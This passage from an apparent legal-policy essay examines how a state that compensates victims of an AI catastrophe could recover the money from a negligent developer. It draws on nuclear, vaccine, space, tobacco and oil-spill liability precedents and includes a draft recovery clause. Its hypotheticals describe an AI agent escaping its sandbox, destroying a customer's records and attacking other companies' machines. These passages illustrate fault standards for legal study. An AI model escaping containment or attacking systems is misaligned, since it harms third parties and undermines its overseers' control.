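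Fault does not affect these payments. If a careless operator causes €1.5 billion of damage, victims receive the full amount, including €800 million from taxpayers. Article 5 of the Brussels Convention gives the states only the right of recourse that the operator already has against other people, so it gives them no claim against the operator.

Recourse is narrow even against others. Under Article 6(f) of the Paris Convention, the operator can recover from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage, or someone who expressly agreed by contract to accept that liability. A technician who sabotages a reactor could probably repay only a small part of €800 million. A large supplier could repay more, but it has little reason to sign such a contract. Where recourse exists, the country whose courts are hearing the case pursues it on behalf of the other contributing states.

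The Paris Convention lets national law decide whether a public health service or social security system that compensates victims can recover the money from the nuclear operator. A health service that has paid for radiation treatment could therefore have a claim even though the treasury has none.

The older Brussels text came much closer to pay-and-recover. Article 5(b) of the OECD's *Convention of 31 January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* allowed states to legislate to recover public funds from an operator "if the damage results from fault on his part". The article required only fault, so a legislature could have chosen ordinary negligence, gross negligence or something harder to prove, and victims would have kept their compensation under any of these standards.

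The current text, which includes amendments agreed in 2004, does not contain that paragraph. A member state that wanted to make a careless operator repay it would now have to reconcile this with Article 6 of the Paris Convention, which makes the operator liable for nuclear damage only under that convention. The state could instead set the operator's liability well above €700 million, which is only the minimum. The operator would then owe the higher amount whether or not it was at fault.

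A similar rule remains in the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. The country where the plant is located ensures a first layer of compensation, and all member countries contribute public money to a second. Article IX(2) lets the plant's country pass a law to recover public funds from the operator if the operator was at fault.

This permits members to adopt pay-and-recover but does not itself create a claim. It is unclear whether any member has done so. Article IX(1) requires members to pass laws that let contributing countries benefit from the operator's own recourse against other people, a right less valuable than the optional one.

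The sums involved are modest. According to the IAEA's 2020 guide, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, the first layer is at least 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), then worth about $411 million. The second could provide about the same again if enough countries joined. In many countries the operator or its insurer pays the first layer, leaving only the second for the state to recover. The UK Government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) explains that the €700 million for which UK operators are already liable under the Paris Convention would satisfy the first-layer requirement.

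Article IX(2) also gives the decision to the country with the most reason to protect the operator. The other members contribute money, but only the country where the plant is located can pass a law making the operator repay them. If it does, the country whose courts hear the case can recover on everyone's behalf. An international fund for AI catastrophes would have the same problem, because most contributors might have no large developer and would depend on the developer's home country to pass a law letting them recover. A treaty could avoid this by requiring every member to provide a right of recourse, at least for gross negligence.

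The Vienna Convention, the IAEA's counterpart to the Paris Convention, has similar limits on recourse. Article X gives the operator a claim only under an express written contract or against an individual who intended to cause damage. The 1997 amendments let a state that has provided public funds benefit from that claim, but they do not give the state a claim against the operator.

### Germany's recourse against operators

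Germany's *Atomic Energy Act* (2016) requires the federal and state governments to indemnify a nuclear operator, up to a limit, when its insurance or other financial security does not cover victims' claims (section 34). The governments can then recover the money from the operator if it caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence (section 37).

This is the closest of these schemes to pay-and-recover. Victims are still covered if the operator was grossly negligent, and the state then has a claim against the company itself. But an operator that was only ordinarily negligent keeps its indemnity.

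Unlike direct public compensation, the German system has victims claim against the operator, which the state promises to indemnify. Under Section 40b, reproduced in Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, an operator's lawsuit for indemnity goes to the regional court where the federal government has its seat. A victim could therefore wait while the operator and the state argue over who must pay. An AI scheme could keep the German recourse rule and let victims apply to the state directly.

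German law also protects victims when the operator is hardly to blame. The text from the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) sets aside the Paris Convention's exceptions to liability for armed conflict and exceptional natural disasters, with a limit for damage in other countries. An equivalent AI scheme would pay victims even if a hostile government had stolen the model and used it in an attack. The state would then probably recover little unless the developer's poor security counted as fault.

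No German nuclear accident has been large enough to test section 37. The section is good evidence that a legislature can write such a rule and that a nuclear industry can operate under it, but it does not show whether a government would sue a large national company after a disaster, or how much the government would collect.

### Why nuclear law protects suppliers

Placing all liability on the operator is called channeling. The IAEA guide gives two main reasons for it. First, courts can decide who is liable without working through lawsuits among the operator, the reactor designer and dozens of suppliers. Second, those other companies do not each have to buy insurance against the same accident, so insurers can use all the cover they are willing to sell to insure the operator.

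The insurance argument would also apply to AI. Suppose insurers will risk at most $6 billion on one AI catastrophe, and six companies helped build or run the model. If all six can be sued for the full loss, each will want its own cover, and the insurers might sell each only $1 billion. If only the developer is liable, they could sell it the whole $6 billion. Its retention could then be $6 billion instead of $2 billion, which would reduce the state's payment in the worked example from $38 billion to $34 billion.

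But this argument concerns suppliers. It is a weaker reason to protect the operator from the state, because the state would be suing a single known defendant and its claim need not lead to lawsuits among suppliers.

The better argument for protecting the operator is that recourse undermines the limit on its liability. The IAEA guide explains that without a limit, operators would struggle to find insurance for the worst accidents. If the law limits an operator's liability to €700 million but lets the state recover another €800 million after a negligent accident, a negligent operator faces €1.5 billion in liability. Investors and insurers will take that into account. Legislators can reasonably allow recourse only for gross negligence, or cap the amount the state can recover.

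Channeling has another drawback when the operator is not the richest company involved. An AI developer may rent its computers from a cloud company with far larger assets. If the cloud company's carelessness let attackers steal the model, channeling would shield the company best able to pay, and taxpayers would bear the $23 billion that the developer could not. The nuclear rule works better when the operator's assets or insurance can cover most of the money that victims need.

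Austria has not ratified the Paris or Vienna conventions. Under its own provision, published by JUSLINE, several people may be liable to a victim, and they normally share the cost according to fault and causation. But a nuclear operator can recover from the others, including its suppliers, only for intentional harm or under an express contract. An AI statute could do the opposite by keeping victims out of the dispute and giving the state claims against both a grossly negligent developer and a grossly negligent cloud company.

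### India's experiment with supplier recourse

India tried a broader right of recourse. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator liable to victims without proof of fault and, like the treaties, let the operator recover under a written contract or from someone who intended to cause damage. Section 17(b) added a claim against a supplier whose equipment had an obvious or hidden defect, or whose services were substandard. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, strongly influenced this provision.

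Under India's nuclear liability law, the claim belonged to the operator. Since India's nuclear operators were state-owned, the public would have benefited indirectly, but the law did not give the government a general right to recover compensation from a careless operator. The operator's liability for a large reactor was limited to 15 billion rupees, about $330 million at the time, and the government was responsible for a further amount above that.

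Foreign suppliers objected, and American companies in particular held back from building reactors in India. They worried about section 17(b) and also about section 46, which preserved legal claims outside the act and might have exposed them to lawsuits with no such limit. In 2015 India created an insurance pool of 15 billion rupees to reassure them, but the large American reactor projects still did not go ahead.

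In December 2025 the Indian parliament replaced the 2010 act with the SHANTI Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies. The new law drops recourse for defective equipment and substandard services, so an operator can again recover only under a written contract or from someone who intended to cause nuclear damage.

India's experience suggests that companies may refuse to enter a market where recourse is broad and its limit uncertain, but the evidence is inconclusive. Foreign reactors were also expensive, land was difficult to acquire, and Westinghouse, one of the main American suppliers, went bankrupt in 2017. Russia continued to build reactors in India while the 2010 law was in force.

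The case applies more directly to chipmakers and cloud companies than to AI developers, who correspond to the operator. Still, a developer could respond to unlimited recourse in one country by withholding its models there. A small country has more reason to worry about this than the United States or the European Union. A clear limit on recourse and a rule against duplicate claims would address part of the suppliers' complaint while preserving some recourse.

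### Price-Anderson and the choice of penalties

Nuclear Engineering International described the US Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, as producing much the same legal framework as the treaties. Unlike the treaties, the Act lets victims sue a supplier as well as the operator, but the operator's insurance and indemnity arrangements cover whoever is liable, so the money still comes from the same source.

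For commercial nuclear plants, private insurance pays first. If that is not enough, the owners of all large American reactors must contribute to a second layer, which brings the total coverage to more than $16 billion. Other plants' owners bear much of the cost that taxpayers would bear under a public backstop. For an AI catastrophe, the same arrangement would divide part of the loss among a handful of developers, and the catastrophe might also put some of them in financial trouble.

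The act also spares victims most disputes about fault after the largest accidents. If the government declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", insurers and indemnified companies must waive the defense that they were not at fault, along with some defenses based on the victim's conduct or a missed deadline. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their losses.

This works only if officials make the declaration. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident did not meet the criteria for one. Victims could still bring claims, but without the waivers. Officials could likewise decide that an AI accident falls below the threshold for a covered event.

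The federal government directly indemnifies the Energy Department's contractors, which run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The indemnity covers even gross negligence and willful misconduct, and the government has no general right to recover what it pays. This is more generous to the company than the launch scheme, and better for victims, who do not lose compensation because of the contractor's misconduct.

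Congress debated that generosity in 1987 and 1988 while renewing the act. Some members worried about moral hazard and wanted the government to be able to recover from grossly negligent contractors. Opponents replied that universities and companies managing laboratories for modest fees would not risk all their assets on the work.

Congress chose penalties instead, allowing the Energy Department to fine a contractor up to $100,000 a day for each violation of its nuclear safety rules. Individuals who knowingly and willfully broke the rules could face criminal charges. The 1988 law exempted the contractors at several named laboratories, including some universities. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for nonprofit contractors but limited their civil penalties in any year to the fees they earned.

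Penalties have an advantage over recourse because the government can impose them before anyone is hurt. It can fine a contractor that leaves a safety system broken for a month, even if no accident follows, and the contractor will usually have the money to pay. Recourse matters only after a disaster, when the company may be close to bankruptcy.

But at the original maximum of $100,000 a day, a single violation would have to continue for about 410 years before the penalties reached the $15 billion the state could collect in the worked example. Fines of that size can enforce routine safety rules, but they are small relative to a catastrophic loss and do little to repay taxpayers. A legislature could both fine developers for dangerous practices as they occur and recover money from them after a catastrophe, but it would have to decide whether earlier fines count toward the later claim.

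### The schemes compared

The table covers third-party losses and gives the rules in each scheme's own text. A state might have other claims under its general law.

| Scheme | Who pays victims beyond the first private layer | What the company's fault changes | Do victims lose cover? | Can the state recover from the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense contracts, Public Law 85-804 | Federal government | Willful misconduct or bad faith by principal officials ends cover for the contractor's property and for government claims that do not arise through subrogation | No | Apparently not |
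| US rocket launches | Federal government, up to a limit and if Congress provides the money | Willful misconduct bars federal payment | Yes, they lose the federal layer | No |
| Paris and Brussels conventions, current texts | The plant's home country, then all member states | Nothing | No | No, although health and social security systems may have a claim under national law |
| Brussels Convention before the 2004 amendments | The plant's home country, then all member states | National law could create a claim for repayment | No | Yes, if national law allowed it |
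| Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997 | The plant's home country, if it has set the operator's liability below the required total | Nothing | No | No |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | All member states | National law may create a claim for repayment | No | Yes, if the plant's home country allows it |
| German Atomic Energy Act | Federal and state governments, through the operator | Deliberate harm or gross negligence allows recourse | No | Yes |
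| Price-Anderson, commercial reactors | Owners of other reactors | Nothing, after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | No | Not applicable, because the industry pays |
| Price-Anderson, Energy Department contractors | Federal government | Breaking safety rules can lead to penalties | No | No |
| India's 2010 act, now replaced | Central government | A supplier's defective equipment or poor service gave the operator a claim against it | No | No |

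## Giving the state a legal claim against the developer

Most existing schemes give the state no claim against a company at fault, so a legislature designing one for AI would have to create the claim. It could rely on subrogation, ask each victim to sign an assignment, write an independent claim into the statute, or make developers promise repayment by contract. The choice determines which defenses the developer can raise and whether the state must prove one large loss or 200,000 smaller ones.

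### Four possible claims

Suppose an accounting firm pays $5,000 a year for the developer's AI agent, and the agent destroys the firm's records. The firm loses $1 million, and the state compensates it in full. If the firm had sued instead, the developer might have raised four defenses:

- Its terms of service limit its liability to a year's fees.
- The firm ignored a critical security update, so the court should reduce the damages for comparative fault, meaning the victim's share of the blame.
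- Much of the loss was lost business, which a court may exclude as pure economic loss. American lawyers call this the economic-loss rule.
- The firm missed the limitation period, which is the legal deadline for suing.

Under *subrogation*, the developer can still raise all four defenses when the state sues. The state may pay $1 million and hold a claim worth only $5,000. The deadline for suing usually runs from the victim's injury or its discovery, so if the compensation office is slow, the deadline can pass before the state is ready to sue.

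A state that took over victims' claims would also benefit from laws that strengthen those claims. For example, the Future of Life Institute's model bill overrides contract terms that limit liability or require arbitration, and it gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

A signed *assignment* gives the state clear proof that it owns the claim, but the developer normally keeps the defenses it had against the victim. The state also needs a signature from every victim. Many American states do not let people assign claims for personal injury, so assignments could be invalid for the most serious harm, and a customer's contract may forbid assignment.

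With subrogation or assignment, the state holds thousands of separate claims. A court can hear them together and decide once whether the developer was negligent. But the developer can still dispute each victim's loss, and it has good reason to if doing so delays payment for years.

A legislature that creates an *independent statutory claim* can decide which defenses apply, when the deadline for suing starts to run, and whether the state may prove its losses in aggregate. But if the statute doesn't address one of these points, a court may apply the ordinary rules for victims' claims.

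Under the *contract* route, the developer agrees to repay the state as a condition of the backstop, so the state can sue on that promise. The agreement can also require the developer to keep records and its parent company to guarantee repayment. An arbitration clause can help with foreign developers, because most countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, whereas a foreign court might refuse to enforce another government's statutory claim.

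A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If an unknown startup or a developer that declined the backstop causes the catastrophe, the state has no contract to enforce. I would therefore base the state's main claim on the statute and use the contract as a supplement.

| Question | Subrogation | Assignment | Independent statutory claim | Contract with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the victim's terms of service limit the claim? | Yes | Yes | Not if the statute overrides them | No |
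| Does the victim's carelessness reduce it? | Yes | Yes | Only if the statute provides for this | Only if the contract provides for this |
| Does the economic-loss rule apply? | Yes | Yes | Not if the statute clearly covers such losses | No, if the developer promised to repay them |
| When does the deadline start to run? | Usually at the victim's injury or its discovery | Usually at the victim's injury or its discovery | At the state's payment, if the statute provides for this | Usually when the developer fails to repay |
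| Can the state prove its losses in aggregate? | Only issues common to all victims | Only issues common to all victims | Yes, if the statute allows it | Yes, if the contract accepts the state's accounts as proof |

### Why an American scheme needs a statute

American courts generally refuse subrogation to a volunteer, meaning someone who pays another's debt without a duty to pay or an interest to protect. If Congress compensated victims out of sympathy after an attack, the developer could argue that the payments were a gift. A law requiring the government to pay, passed before the attack, would largely defeat that argument.

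Another rule prevents an insurer from using subrogation against its own customer over the risk it insured. A developer that had paid a fee for the backstop could claim to be such a customer.

The government cannot count on the courts to give it a claim of its own, either. *United States v. Standard Oil* (1947), a U.S. Supreme Court case, began when a Standard Oil truck hit a soldier, John Etzel, in Los Angeles. The government spent $123.45 on his hospital care and $69.31 on his pay while he was disabled. Etzel accepted $300 and released the company and its driver from all his claims. The government sued for its own losses, arguing that the company owed it the money directly for interfering with its relationship with a soldier.

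The Court refused to create that liability. It held that protecting the federal treasury was a matter for Congress, which could pass a law whenever it wished. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, seeing no reason why taxpayers should relieve a wrongdoer of part of its normal liability because the victim was a soldier.

In a footnote, the Court was willing to assume that Etzel's release, which fully disposed of his own claim, would not have canceled a debt the company owed directly to the government. The form of the state's claim would therefore matter in an AI scheme, because victims who settled early with the developer could destroy a subrogation claim but not an independent one.

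In 1962, Congress gave the federal government a right to recover medical costs. The U.S. Code's *Recovery by United States* lists a direct right to recover, subrogation and assignment in its heading. Under the section, the direct right is "independent of the rights of the injured or diseased person", but it arises only in circumstances that make someone else liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). The government may therefore have no claim if the victim never had a valid one.

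Courts may also read such a law narrowly. In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies, partly under the 1962 law, to recover what it had spent on smokers' health care. A federal judge dismissed that part of the case in 2000, finding that Congress had not intended the law to cover Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people.

The Stafford Act, a federal disaster law, lets the government recover disaster costs only from a person who intentionally caused the disaster, so a merely careless AI developer would owe nothing under it.

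### The swine flu program of 1976

Congress came close to pay-and-recover in 1976. Early that year, doctors found a new influenza virus at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It seemed to resemble the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so the government decided to vaccinate almost the whole population. The vaccine manufacturers could not buy insurance at a price they would accept and threatened to stop production.

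The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 94-380* (1976) made the federal government the only defendant for injuries and deaths from the vaccine. If a victim sued a manufacturer, the Attorney General could certify that the case concerned the program, and the government would replace the manufacturer as defendant. The law also protected distributors, clinics and health workers who gave the vaccine without charge and followed the consent rules.

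After paying a victim, the government could recover the damages and its legal costs from any participant whose ordinary negligence or breach of contract had caused them. This independent statutory claim applied "notwithstanding any provision of State law".

The government's liability was wider than its right to recover. Victims could sue on any legal theory that state law allowed against the participant, including strict liability. If a manufacturer had been careful but was strictly liable under state law, the government paid the victim and could not recover the money from the manufacturer.

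The program vaccinated about 45 million people before officials stopped it in December 1976, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal disease of the nerves. The expected epidemic never came, but people filed claims over the vaccine.

Compensation was slow. By December 15, 1978, the government had paid 11 claims, for a total of about $36,600, according to the General Accounting Office (1979), Congress's auditor. Another 2,959 claims, for just over $3 billion, were pending. By October 1980, people had filed 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits, and the government had paid $13.2 million. The office found that settled claims had taken an average of 611 days to process. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) reported payments of more than $73 million, using figures from December 1983.

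Replacing the defendant does not by itself get money to victims quickly. At first, the government still required victims to prove their cases. In June 1978 it stopped requiring people with Guillain-Barré syndrome to prove negligence. They then had to show only that the vaccine had caused the disease and what harm they had suffered.

No manufacturer is known to have repaid any of this money. In early 1979, the General Accounting Office reported that none of the claims had yet shown negligence by a manufacturer, so the government had not sued one. Later records are sparse. In a request approved by the US National Archives (1995), the Justice Department counted more than 4,000 administrative claims in all, but it had already destroyed all but a handful of the case files.

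The government could probably have collected any money it won. The manufacturers had $230 million of cover against government recovery suits, more than three times what the government had paid by the end of 1983. They self-insured the first $10 million and bought the rest from insurance companies for a premium of $8.7 million.

The government funded both the $10 million and the premium because it treated them as costs of producing the vaccine. It would get back any unused part of the $10 million, with interest, but none of the premium. The government had in effect bought the companies insurance against its own lawsuits. An AI scheme should make developers pay for their own cover, though a developer that sells to the government may try to include the cost in its prices.

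The lack of recoveries has better explanations. The harm came from a rare side effect that the manufacturers had little reason to expect, not from a contaminated batch. The main legal problem was that the consent form did not mention Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the government was partly responsible for that because the law had put it in charge of the form. If a government agency had tested an AI model and approved its release, the developer would have a similar argument.

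The settlement policy may have mattered too. When a government pays without asking who was negligent, its payments produce no evidence for a later recovery suit. Faster payment is worth the loss of that evidence, but the state then needs its own investigation into fault.

The federal government did use its right to recover. In November 1976, Janet Vincek received the vaccine through a county health department in New York and suffered severe nerve damage in one arm. The government paid her $150,000 in July 1981, then sued the county and the state in May 1983. Both argued that the government had sued too late.

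In *United States v. New York* (1984), a federal district court allowed the case to continue. The judge held that the government was enforcing its own right to reimbursement, so the deadline for suing ran from the payment, not from the injection more than six years earlier. The decision shows how a statutory claim can survive a slow compensation process. The government still had to prove that the county had been negligent, and the decision doesn't show whether it ever collected.

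Three parts of the 1976 law are relevant to AI:

- Participants had to help the government handle claims. If one refused, a court could put it back in the lawsuit as the defendant in place of the government. This threatens the company, but it also deprives the victim of a defendant that can certainly pay. An AI scheme should penalize the developer without changing who pays the victim.
- The government had to sue a participant in the district where it lived or had its main place of business. A company may prefer its local jury, so an AI statute could offer a wider choice of court.
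- Every six months, after a first report within a year, the responsible department had to tell Congress which recovery claims it had brought and give detailed reasons for those it had not. This is cheap to copy, and it makes it harder for a government to let a claim lapse quietly.

Congress applied the same design to smallpox vaccine in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The government could still recover for breach of contract, but ordinary negligence was no longer a sufficient ground. It was replaced by gross negligence, recklessness, illegal conduct or willful misconduct.

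### Space laws that make the operator repay

France and Britain, unlike the United States, make private operators repay some of what the state owes other countries under the space treaties.

The French Space Operations Act of 2008 lets the state recover from the operator any compensation it has paid under the space treaties, except for amounts the operator's insurance has covered. The state does not have to prove fault. The authorization for a licensed operation caps the amount the state can recover, generally at €50 million to €70 million, but the cap does not apply if the operator's fault was intentional. The state cannot recover anything if the damage came from an attack on state interests.

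Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims arising from their space activities. The company protects the state, which is the reverse of the usual indemnity. The operator's license can limit the amount, and the government has generally set the limit at €60 million for ordinary satellite missions.

These laws suit a licensing system because the government knows every operator and can set terms before a launch. They also avoid the problems of subrogation, since the state's claim depends on what it had to pay, not on what each victim could have proved. An AI law could use the same structure for developers above a certain size.

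With a cap of €60 million, the state would recover less than 0.2 percent of the $38 billion in the worked example. The laws also have not been seriously tested. The best-known claim under the space liability treaty concerned a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million and had no private operator to recover it from.

### Proving a mass claim in aggregate

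Canadian provinces have gone further in letting a government prove its losses without proving each one individually. British Columbia passed a law in 1997 to recover from tobacco companies the cost of treating smokers. A court struck it down in 2000, mainly because it applied too far outside the province, and the province passed a narrower version the same year.

The Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act gives the provincial government a "direct and distinct" action in its own right, expressly not a subrogated claim. If the government sues on an aggregate basis, it need not identify any smoker, prove what made a particular person ill, or show what that person's treatment cost. The companies cannot demand individual patients' records, but a court can order the release of a statistically meaningful sample with names removed.

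The province must still prove that the manufacturer breached a duty to people who smoked or might start, that smoking can cause the disease, and that the product was on sale in the province during the breach. The court then presumes that the breach led people to smoke and that smoking made some of them ill. It calculates the total cost and divides it among the manufacturers by market share. A manufacturer can reduce the amount it owes by proving that its breach did not cause the smoking or the disease.

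The companies argued that the act was unfair because it applied to past conduct, shifted part of the burden of proof and singled out one industry. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the act. The court reasoned that legislatures may change the rules of civil lawsuits and that judges would still weigh the evidence independently. Every other province adopted similar legislation and sued the companies.

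British Columbia sued under the new act in 2001, but the three main companies did not reach a final settlement until 2025, after six years under court protection from their creditors. They agreed to pay C$32.5 billion, of which the provinces and territories were to receive about C$24.7 billion over many years. The governments' share was roughly 5 percent of the more than C$500 billion they had claimed.

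None of the provincial claims had reached a final judgment at trial, so the aggregate formula remains largely unproven as a way of calculating damages. But it did help give the provinces a claim so large that the companies could not settle their other debts without also settling with the provinces.

An AI case would be easier in some respects than a tobacco case. Smoking harms people over decades, and doctors often cannot tell whether it caused a particular illness. A cyberattack leaves dated records, and the compensation office would already have a file on every payment. The state would therefore use aggregate proof mainly to save time, and would check its accounts against samples.

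American courts may insist on more protection for the defendant. Florida passed its own law in 1994 to help it sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating poor patients, partly by allowing statistical evidence. The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 1996 but rejected a provision that let the state withhold the patients' identities, because the companies needed them to challenge improper payments. An AI statute should therefore give the developer's lawyers confidential access to the claim files.

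### What happens to the $38 billion

The worked example has so far assumed that the state can prove a claim large enough to take all $15 billion that remains collectible. Under subrogation, the state may not be able to prove a claim that large.

Suppose the $40 billion loss breaks down as before, and the developer's business customers suffered $4 billion of the $7 billion in property damage. Their contracts limit the developer's liability to a combined $100 million. Parties with no contract with the developer suffered the other $3 billion, and their poor security made them 20 percent to blame. Suppose also that the developer was negligent and every claim was filed on time.

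| Type of loss | Victims' loss | What victims could have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Property of the developer's customers | $4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Other people's property | $3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Pure economic loss | $30 billion | $0 |
| Total | $40 billion | $5.5 billion |

The developer has already paid its $2 billion retention. If all of that counts toward its liability, the state can recover only $3.5 billion by subrogation, and taxpayers bear $34.5 billion of the $38 billion. The developer keeps $11.5 billion that creditors with better claims could have taken.

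This result depends on what counts as property damage. If a court treated corrupted data as damaged property, the businesses that the attack hit directly might also have been able to claim their $12 billion in lost business. That would raise the state's claim to at most $15.5 billion, enough to take everything left. Lawyers could argue over this question for years.

An independent claim for the full $38 billion avoids the argument. The state collects the remaining $15 billion, and taxpayers bear $23 billion. But calling the claim independent in the statute isn't enough. If the statute copied the 1962 medical-costs law and made the claim depend on the developer being liable in tort to each victim, the claim could still exclude the $30 billion of economic loss. The state would then have a claim for only $8 billion, even if it escaped the contract limits and the reductions for careless victims.

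Developers can reasonably object that the wider claim would make them help pay for the legislature's generosity. Ordinary negligence law might make them pay $5.5 billion in total, but they would owe far more under the wider claim because the state had chosen to compensate people whom the courts would have turned away.

One answer is that courts apply the economic-loss rule largely because they fear endless claims from an unlimited group of people. A compensation statute defines the group and the losses in advance, which removes much of the reason for that fear. The developer also benefits, because the state pays the victims and a careful developer owes no more than its retention. Still, a legislature that finds $38 billion excessive should openly narrow the recoverable losses rather than leave the result to subrogation and the chance terms of each victim's contract.

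### An illustrative recourse clause

The draft below assumes that the statute already defines a covered event, the developer and the qualifying victims. The brackets mark where the fault trigger goes.

> **Recovery from the developer**
>
> (1) The Fund must pay every eligible claimant and does not pay as a volunteer.
>
> (2) If [the developer was at fault] and this contributed to the covered event, the State may recover from the developer the compensation the Fund has paid, with interest and reasonable legal costs. This claim belongs to the State and does not depend on any claimant's right to sue.
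>
> (3) The following are not defenses: a contract with or release by a claimant; a claimant's carelessness; any rule against recovery of economic loss; or the AI system's having acted autonomously.
>
> (4) The State may prove its payments in aggregate, using the Fund's accounts and statistical samples. The developer may inspect the claim files in confidence, and the court must deduct any payment the developer shows to have been ineligible.
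>
> (5) The State may sue once the Fund has made an interim payment, and must sue within three years of the Fund's final payment for the event.
>
> (6) The court must deduct what the developer or its insurers have already paid for the same losses.
>
> (7) No indemnity from the State covers the developer's liability under this section.
>
> (8) The State also takes over claimants' rights by subrogation, up to the amount paid, but may not recover the same loss twice.
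>
> (9) If the State has not sued within two years of the Fund's first payment, the Attorney General must publish detailed reasons.

Paragraph 3 stops the developer from relying on a claimant's carelessness. The compensation office should already have reduced payments to large organizations that ignored critical updates, and a second reduction in court would reopen thousands of files. Paragraph 7 avoids the circular result that seems possible under the standard defense indemnity.

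The draft leaves open what happens if the government contributed to the disaster, for example by ordering a developer to release a model early. A court could reduce the state's claim in proportion to the government's contribution, but the legislature should specify that the victims' payments stay the same.

The state should also pass the law before a catastrophe. The Canadian court accepted retroactive liability for tobacco companies, but in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the business. A developer facing a $38 billion claim under a law passed after the attack would cite that case.

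## Choosing the degree of fault that triggers recovery

In the worked example, the degree of fault required for recovery determines whether the state can claim $38 billion or nothing after the attack. Besides negligence, gross negligence and willful misconduct, a legislature could choose recklessness, or let the state recover without proving fault. It must also decide whose fault counts as the company's.

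### The same release under each standard

Suppose a developer builds an agent for business customers. The agent is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other machines, but an internal test shows that it can get out. The safeguard described earlier, which would halve the chance of the $40 billion attack, costs $100 million, mostly because it delays the release.

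A careful developer installs the safeguard, repeats the test and finds no more escapes. After release, the agent escapes by a route that no competent tester would have thought to check. The state could recover only under *strict recovery*, which makes the developer repay whether or not it was at fault.

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances. Suppose the test log records the escape, but the engineer who reads it blames faulty equipment and doesn't repeat the test. The managers never hear about it, and the developer releases the agent without the safeguard. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) describes the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss it prevents. The safeguard would have cost a quarter of the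 expected loss it prevents, so leaving it out is negligent.

The developer could not avoid liability by showing that its competitors were just as lax. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

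Lawyers disagree about whether *gross negligence* depends on the defendant's state of mind. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), a judgment on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, records both positions. The US government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care required, or a failure to take even slight care, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. BP argued that the defendant must also have known of the risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to it.

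Suppose the head of testing knows that the agent escaped once. She could repeat the test in a day, but she assumes the result was a fluke and approves the release. Skipping a one-day test when $40 billion is at stake is an extreme departure from reasonable care, so she is grossly negligent under the government's definition. She is not grossly negligent under BP's definition, because she did not believe there was a danger.

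For *recklessness*, the court used the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A person is reckless if they know, or have reason to know, facts that would make a reasonable person see a risk substantially greater than negligence requires, whether or not they see it themselves. Suppose the head of testing reads that the agent escaped in 40 of 100 runs and broke into other machines each time. If she releases it anyway, she is reckless even if she sincerely trusts customers' security to stop it.

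The Restatement's definition concerns physical harm. A statute that copied it might not cover an agent likely to empty thousands of bank accounts without injuring anyone.

*Willful misconduct* includes an intentional act by someone who knows that it will probably cause injury. Suppose managers know that the agent will probably attack other companies once customers connect it to the internet, and they release it anyway to beat a competitor. The release is willful misconduct even though nobody wants an attack. In the oil spill case, both sides agreed that willful misconduct also includes recklessness, though other legal systems may define it more narrowly.

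A trigger that requires knowledge of probable harm could fail to cover an executive who knowingly accepts a small chance of catastrophe. If she reads an accurate report of a 2 percent chance of a $40 billion loss and decides to accept it, she knows that the loss probably will not happen. It would be better to ask whether she knowingly took a risk that was plainly unreasonable given both its likelihood and its size.

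### Oil spills and the Deepwater Horizon

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes companies liable for spills without proof of fault, but usually only up to a limit. The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* sets the basic limit for an offshore well at all cleanup costs plus $75 million, an amount that the government adjusts for inflation. The company loses this limit if any of the following proximately caused the spill, meaning that the link was direct enough for the law to count:

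- gross negligence
- willful misconduct
- violation of an applicable federal safety, construction or operating regulation

It also loses the limit if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses reasonable cooperation with the cleanup, or disobeys certain government orders without good reason. An AI statute could copy these rules. A developer that concealed an escaped agent for a week would then owe the state money even if it had been careful before the release.

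The best-known test of these standards followed the blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. Eleven people died, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig sank, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The government sought penalties under the Clean Water Act, which uses the same two fault terms. A finding of gross negligence or willful misconduct would raise the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel.

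The central mistake was misjudging a safety test. The crew reduced the pressure in the well to check that its cement and steel lining were keeping oil and gas out. The readings conflicted, which meant the well had failed, but Don Vidrine, BP's representative on the rig, declared the test a success. About an hour later Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, told him that the readings did not support this. They still had about 36 minutes to act. Neither man ordered a new test, and Vidrine told the crew to keep removing the heavy drilling mud that had been holding the oil and gas down and replacing it with seawater.

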